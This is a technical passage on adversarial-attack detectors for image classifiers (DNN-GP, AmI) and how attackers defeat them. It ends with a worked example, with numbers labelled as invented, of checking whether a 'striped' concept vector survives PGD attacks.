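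Wang and colleagues report that DNN-GP detected 100% of the CIFAR-10 images altered by FGSM, PGD, the C&W attack and an attack that changes only three pixels, and at least 99.8% of those altered by DeepFool and JSMA. The false positive rate was 4% for all six attacks. DNN-GP also detected all images with natural corruptions such as blur and noise, with a false positive rate below 5%.

These figures are surprisingly good, given that the paper reports that DeepFool changes the nearest concept at only about 1.6 of the 64 positions on average, and that the average distances of clean and attacked images overlap when the perturbation is small. The false positive rate also equals the share of training images that the SVM was set to treat as abnormal, $\nu = 0.04$. If the rate was measured on training images, it would be about 4% almost automatically, and a detector that rejected every new image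 would produce the same table. Wang and colleagues describe drawing their test images from the test set, so the rate may not have come from training images. But they define the false positive rate inconsistently, once as the share of faulty images accepted as normal and once as the share of normal images rejected. Measuring the rate on new clean images, saved and scaled in exactly the same way as the attacked ones, would show whether the detector distinguishes attacked images from new clean ones.

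Even if the figures are right, an alarm from DNN-GP means the image is unusual, not that an explanation has failed. DNN-GP reacts to blur as well as to attacks, and a classifier may handle a slightly blurred image of a truck just as it handles a sharp one.

### How a detector built on interpretable units fared

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) presented an earlier detector, AmI, which relied directly on the meaning of units in VGG-Face, a face recognition network. They assumed that the network recognises ordinary faces by features such as eyes and noses, while an attack works through units that people can't interpret.

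AmI, a method for detecting attacks on face recognition networks, finds the units for noses with two tests. It replaces the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and records which units change a lot. It then pastes the original nose into other faces and records which units change little. Units that meet both conditions are called "witnesses" for noses, and there were at most 19 witnesses per facial feature in any layer. AmI then runs a second copy of the network with the witnesses strengthened and other highly active units weakened. If the two copies identify different people, it rejects the image as an attack.

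AmI caught an average of 94% of attacked images across seven kinds of attack and wrongly rejected 9.91% of clean ones, but it is less clear whether this was because of what the units mean. Weakening the non-witness units alone caught most of the attacks. Leaving out all the witnesses for one facial feature, such as the nose, usually changed the detection rate by less than five percentage points, though it raised false positives to between 18% and 27%. Repeating the test with randomly chosen units as witnesses would show how much the units' meaning contributes. Dong and colleagues' findings also cast doubt on the underlying assumption, because the unit for birds' heads responded to attacked images that the network misclassified as birds.

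Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that AmI is not robust. He chose a wrong identity at random and attacked the original network, ignoring AmI, until it was highly confident in that identity. The attack succeeded if both copies of the network made the same mistake. Otherwise, he tried again. This always worked eventually, after a median of 25 attempts, so AmI's detection rate fell to 0%.

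If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, a median of 25 attempts would imply a success rate of about 2.7%. AmI would then have caught about 97% of single attempts, in line with its published results. The two evaluations differ mainly in whether the attacker can retry and check which attempts succeeded. An attacker with a copy of the detector can do both.

In their re-evaluation, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, traced much of AmI's performance to one setting. AmI strengthens a witness with activation $v$ to

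$$v' = 1.15\,v + \Big(1 - e^{-(v-\min)/(\beta\sigma)}\Big)v,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations. For a witness three standard deviations above the minimum, the published $\beta = 60$ multiplies the activation by 1.20, and $\beta = 5$ multiplies it by 1.60. With $\beta = 60$, Ma and colleagues detected only 19% to 66% of the attacks they tried. They matched the published rates, which ranged from 85% to 98%, only by choosing a different $\beta$ for almost every attack.

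With $\beta = 5$, AmI also caught the examples that had evaded it when Ma and colleagues repeated Carlini's attack. But those examples had been selected because they evaded AmI at $\beta = 60$, and an attacker could select new ones that evade it at $\beta = 5$. Ma and colleagues give no false positive rate for this setting, and stronger changes to the network could make its predictions differ from the original network's on clean faces too.

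Detectors that did well on a fixed set of attacks have failed against attackers who knew about the detector. The published tests of SAEgis don't include such an attacker. Wang and colleagues did try attacks guided by their detector, and fewer than 1% succeeded. That result may overstate the detector's robustness, because choosing the nearest concept is a step function that gives an attacker no useful gradient, so a gradient-based attack may fail even when evasion is possible. Carlini therefore urges researchers to find out why an attack failed before they call a defence effective.

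### Checking one concept vector

A practitioner can test in advance whether an explanation still holds after a particular change, using images available in both clean and altered form. The following example, whose numbers are all invented, checks the claim that a network recognises zebras partly by their stripes. It uses a concept vector $v$ for "striped" from a middle layer.

The test needs 200 photographs of striped objects and 200 of plain objects of the same kinds, such as shirts and cushions, so that the vector can't separate the two groups by object type. It also needs 200 photographs of zebras. PGD attacks all 600 photographs towards "banana". They share a target because attacking striped objects towards "zebra" and plain ones towards "horse" could separate the two groups even if the layer no longer represented stripes.

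Two comparisons show what to expect without an attack. One uses copies of the images with random noise of the same size as the perturbation, and the other uses clean photographs from a second source to show how much the results vary naturally. It also helps to refit the concept vector many times, because the results can depend on the random seed. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) fitted a vector for "tail" in VGG-16 with 50 random seeds, and the share of cat photographs it retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%. They used random vectors instead of photographs as the contrasting examples, which may have made the results less stable. The range narrowed to 62–90% when they used small perturbations to move the examples away from the classifier's boundary and averaged ten vectors.

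The first step in noticing a failure is to recompute the explanation on the altered images. Here, that means measuring the share of altered zebra photographs for which the "zebra" score has a positive slope along $v$.

- For meaning, compute the position $h(x)\cdot v/\|v\|$ for every striped and plain object, and count how often the striped member of a random pair has the higher value.
- A single vector doesn't rebuild the whole layer, so the fidelity check has to be adapted. Let $d$ be the difference between the average representations of striped and plain objects. The share of it that $v$ fails to rebuild is $1 - (d\cdot v)^2/(\|d\|^2\|v\|^2)$.
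- For effect, delete $v$ from the zebras' representations and measure how far the "zebra" score falls. As a control, remove an equally long piece in a random direction.

| Invented results | Clean | Random noise | Second source | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras with a positive slope | 92% | 91% | 88% | 85% |
| Meaning: pairs ranked correctly | 94% | 93% | 89% | 62% |
| Fidelity: share not rebuilt | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
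| Effect: fall in "zebra" score | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Control: random direction | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The vector now ranks striped above plain objects only 62% of the time, slightly more often than chance (50%), and deleting it lowers the "zebra" score by less than a quarter as much as it did on clean images. This is easy to miss from the slope alone, because 85% is close to the value for the second source and a positive slope doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the correct rankings on clean images varied between 87% and 96% over 50 refits, then neither noise, the choice of photographs nor unstable fitting explains the fall to 62%.

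The average positions help show what went wrong. Suppose striped objects averaged 5.0 and plain ones 2.0 on clean images, with a threshold of 3.5, and the attack changed the averages to 3.6 and 3.0. The gap has shrunk from 3.0 to 0.6, so no new threshold can repair the vector. If the averages had instead risen to 7.0 and 4.0, with the same spread, the old threshold would misclassify about 64% of the plain objects as striped. The ranking would still be as good as before, so recalibrating the threshold would be enough.

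The next step is to fit a new vector to half of the attacked objects and test it on the other half. If it ranks 88% of pairs correctly, the layer still contains information about stripes that the old vector misses. Deleting the new vector from the attacked zebras shows whether the network uses that information. If the "zebra" score falls by 2.8, the network still relies on stripes and only the old vector is out of date. If the score falls by 0.8, the network has largely stopped relying on stripes, and the original claim holds for clean photographs but not for attacked ones.

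The test for stylised images uses a copy of each image redrawn in its own style instead of random noise, and someone has to label the stripes again. The test for attacks is worth repeating with C&W, which disturbs the hidden layers less than PGD does, and with an attack that tries to change the image's position along $v$ without changing the prediction. A vector that passes with PGD may still fail when an attack targets it directly.
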